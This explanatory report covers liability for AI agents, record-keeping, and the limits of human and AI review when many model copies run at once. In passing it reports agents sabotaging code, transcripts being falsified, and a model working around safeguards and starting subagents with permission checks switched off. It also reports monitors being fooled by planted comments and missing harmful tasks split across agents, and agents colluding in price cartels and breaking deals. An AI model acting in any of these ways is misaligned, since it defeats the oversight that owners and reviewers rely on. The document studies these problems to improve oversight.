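Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never ruled on whether the design was defective.

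The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and some lost data, so the haulage company couldn't use it to recover lost income. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses. A business that loses money is more likely to sue the owner, who may then try to recover the money from the provider, though the contract between them often limits what the provider has to pay.

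A provider can also be an agent in the legal sense, since it is a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that software used by many employers had unlawfully screened him out. In 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday, the supplier, could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. One provider's software can affect applicants to thousands of employers, so a single case against a provider can cover far more people than a case against one employer.

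Which party should pay for the cancelled contract depends on what went wrong. If the employer let every instance send email when the instances only needed to read it, the employer was careless. If the employer had restricted the instance to folder 7 and the provider's software ignored the restriction, the employer has a strong claim against the provider.

### Proving which instance acted

The haulage company only has to show that one of the 111 instances sent the email, not that it was subagent 4-7, because they all have the same owner. But the employer needs to know which instance it was before it can fix the fault or claim against the provider.

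Reid and colleagues describe three reasons why tracing harm to one instance can fail. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but so complicated that nobody can find the decisive step, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records solve the first problem and help with the second. For the third, Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for each system, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding one instance to blame.

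Identification matters much more when the instances have different owners. Suppose a small shop's website collapses under requests from copies of one shopping agent working for 2,000 people. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter show that he hadn't caused the injury. That rule suits two careless defendants who are both in court, but it fits 2,000 users poorly, since each sent a few harmless requests and most don't know that the shop exists. Only the provider could have seen the traffic as a whole and limited it. That is a good argument for holding the provider responsible, though existing law may not do so.

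The evidence also has to be reliable. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that an agent's own account is only a claim, and that companies should rely on records that are kept by the systems the agent acts on and that the agent can't access. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security services, but the falsified transcripts from OpenAI's July incident support it.

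Records must also last long enough. The same article reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. An owner that keeps Claude Code's subagent transcripts for the default 30 days would have deleted them six weeks before the tip was discovered. The EU directive gives companies a reason to keep more, because a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't. Keeping transcripts longer also adds risk, since they may contain customers' personal data and confidential contracts. An owner can reduce that risk by keeping the short entries on parent, task and permissions for years, and keeping full transcripts that long only for instances that could spend money, change records or contact outsiders.

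## Checking the work of a large population of copies

Suppose a firm runs 200 instances that each submit three changes an hour, and a person needs ten minutes to review each change. The instances submit 600 changes an hour, which take 100 hours to review, so the firm needs 100 reviewers working at any time, or one for every two instances. If the instances run day and night, the firm needs 16,800 hours of reviewing a week, or 420 people working 40 hours each.

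Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers can keep up only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time. When the load grows by a steady percentage, hiring helps only for a while. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the day they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Naito was writing about patent offices and courts, which have to deal with whatever people submit. The owner of many AI copies has an advantage over them because it can reduce the load by starting fewer copies.

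### A company whose output tripled

In June 2025, a software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

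| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

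Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at another large software company. Since AI-assisted coding began, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier, while 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing. Reviewers used to decide how closely to check a change partly by who had written it. One said every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's work.

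### How many agents one person can supervise

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three, and participants' maximum was generally between three and eight. In an experiment with 16 developers, a planning tool and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25. Participants finished 63% more tasks per minute, but they didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents.

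More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents by October, but that figure doesn't show how closely they watched the agents. A developer running seven Claude sessions wrote in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (julien.danjou.info) that the practical output was limited to what one person could review and merge.

The limit depends on how often each instance needs attention. In the example above, an instance produces a change every 20 minutes and each review takes ten, so one person can handle two instances. If an instance took two hours to produce a change and the review still took ten minutes, one person could handle twelve. But longer tasks tend to produce larger changes, which take longer to review.

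Reviewers also miss many errors, even when they don't have many agents' work to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 scientific peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by their coding agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people and agents working together got one task wrong in ten of twelve attempts, and several participants had checked mainly the final result.

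A reviewer's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 36 people who felt sure of a coding agent's work but missed its hidden faults, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems. Time pressure probably makes reviewers less accurate. Naito cites research which found that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less valid on average.

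### Reviewing less than everything

With five reviewers instead of 100, the firm can review 30 of its 600 hourly changes, or 240 of the 4,800 in an eight-hour day. If it picks them at random and a tenth of all changes contain the same fault, about 24 of the 240 will have it. Because the instances are copies, a reviewer who recognises the fault can then search the other changes for it. But if only one change that day is disastrous, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, and a reviewer who notices a third of major errors would catch it less than 2% of the time. Choosing changes by risk, such as those that affect payments, improves the odds only if the firm knows which kinds of change are dangerous.

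Automatic tests can cover every change, but they check only what somebody thought to test, and only if they run. *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes a change meant to stop one group of users from reading another group's data. The test results were 911 passed, 29 skipped and none failed. The only test of the new protection was among those skipped, and it failed when it finally ran. The author found out because the agent had reported that it hadn't yet tested the change on a live database. A summary stating only that no tests failed would have hidden the problem.

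The firm could also slow its output to what people can review. Five reviewers can keep up with ten instances, so the firm would lose the work of the other 190, and the reviewers would still miss errors. It makes more sense to slow down only the actions that are hard to undo and let instances read and draft freely.

### Can automated review keep pace?

Reviewing instances are as easy to copy as the instances they check. At $100 an hour per person, human review of all 600 changes costs $10,000 an hour. If an instance could review a change for $1, the cost would fall to $600 an hour. People miss a lot, so an automated reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when an agent and a human audit each checked 340 statistical claims, they agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. In Newman and colleagues' survey,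 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and only 4% said it had made them worse.

Automated review hasn't clearly reduced the work left for people. The survey respondents who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, submissions rose by about 8% from people and 5% from bots, which increased the maintainers' workload. The rise in human submissions came mostly in the first month and later reversed.

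People and AI reviewers also catch different errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), agents often diagnosed problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Replacing all the human reviewers would therefore remove a check that more copies may not provide.

### Reviewers that share a model with the reviewed

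Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. A second reviewer with independent errors would reduce that to 1%, but a second copy with the same blind spots would leave it at 10%. The reviewers' effective team size, meaning the number of independent reviewers they are equivalent to, therefore matters more than how many reviewers there are.

A model judges its own work least reliably in the conversation where it did that work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) reports tests of ten models, which often rated their actions as safer or more correct in that conversation than in a fresh context. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed instructions in a planted malicious comment. In another test, correct code had a 99% chance of being rated above incorrect code when the model judged it in a fresh context, but only an 89% chance when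 the model rated it in the same response that produced it. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. An owner can therefore avoid much of it by having a new instance check the work without seeing the earlier conversation.

A copy that reviews another copy's work in a fresh context still has the blind spots that come from their shared weights. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may come partly from the second model's ability, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, and a weaker outside model was no better than a copy of the original.

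Stronger models may still miss errors in their copies' work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities rose. Some of the apparent favouritism comes from coding style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models preferred Haiku's code about 64% of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers put all the code into the same style. Using a single style makes comparisons between solutions fairer, but it doesn't help a reviewer find errors it wouldn't recognise in any code.

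Copies can also all decide not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had instances of Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts containing figures from company accounts, with a prompt that gave the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake. In one experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they had looked up a line that exposed it. But in almost every review, the instance checked either everything or nothing, switching near the point where checking became worthwhile. A small change in the stated costs could therefore make a whole population of reviewers stop checking at once. Owners can prevent this by specifying which checks are compulsory.

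Anderson recommends that monitors always use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. This is sensible but offers limited protection, because models from rival companies also share many errors.

### One failure in 100,000 runs

If one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong, an owner with 1,000 runs a day will see a failure every 100 days on average. With a million runs a day, the same agent will fail about ten times a day, so the owner will need people who deal with failures every day.

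A few hundred test runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. An agent with that rate has only a 0.3% chance of failing at all in 300 runs. If n independent runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 runs that limit is 1%, and a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day at a million runs a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. The test runs also have to resemble real use, and runs that are too similar to each other provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

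Very rare misbehavior can still matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The model sometimes worked around safeguards, and very rarely started subagents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a run can include many completions, so the share of affected runs could be higher.

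In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by estimating each request's probability of causing a failure, rather than recording only whether it caused one. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities changed as the number of requests grew. If the highest probability is written as 10^(−k), k shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. In this illustrative table, the first two rows stand for measurements and the last two are forecasts.

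| Number of requests | k for the riskiest request | Its chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts rely on only the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. Jones and colleagues also assume that real requests come from the same mix as the test requests, and their forecasts don't cover failures from interactions between instances.

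### When failures arrive together

Because copies tend to make the same mistakes, an average of ten failures a day may come in batches. Suppose each batch has 10,000 failures, caused by something that many instances read. A batch then occurs about once every 1,000 days on average, and a team that can repair 20 failures a day needs 500 days to deal with it. If batches occur at random, the owner has nearly an even chance of going two years without a failure and concluding that the agents are safe.

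Real failures fall somewhere between these extremes. Anderson points out that many of an AI company's agents share a code repository, and that something in it could make all of them misbehave at once. This could happen even if the model has no lasting hidden goal, so tests for such goals provide little reassurance.

Owners can reduce the size of some batches of failures. If an owner gives a new instruction to 1% of the instances first, a bad instruction causes about 100 failures instead of 10,000. This doesn't help when a website or another company's software causes the failures, so the owner also needs a way to stop many instances quickly.

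### Harm that no single record shows

Suppose 100 instances each manage appointments for a different hospital department. Each moves 20 patients to next Monday, when its department has room. A reviewer who reads the records one at a time will find each decision sensible, but could miss that 2,000 extra patients will arrive at the same reception desk on Monday.

To catch harm spread across many copies, a reviewer has to look at their combined actions. Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that does more than follow each agent separately, and cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that such monitoring can miss a harmful task divided among several agents. Owners can limit totals, such as money spent, files deleted or patients booked on one day, and can have someone review all the changes that affect one system together. But nobody can list every important total in advance,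 and the combined records may be too long for any one reviewer, human or AI.

### What developers measure about groups

Developers' published tests of groups of agents mostly measure performance. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a group scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a group version of BrowseComp, a group programming test and a comparison of software for running groups. Anthropic lists all three under capabilities, and the alignment chapter has no separate section on groups.

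Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to measuring how agents treat each other. The testing company Andon Labs built it from Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena, several agents compete in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the single-agent benchmark's main score averages only five runs per model.

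In a July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition, TechFeed reports, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Somebody has to read the agents' messages to find the attempted cartel and the broken promise, because the final balances show neither.

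Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models and wasn't found to deceive anyone. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

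These agents are rivals with separate businesses, so the Arena doesn't test how copies behave when they all work for one owner, including whether a bad idea would spread among them or whether they would all stop when told to. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. The number of agents may matter too. The July round had three, while about 1,200 instances used the message board at OpenAI that month.
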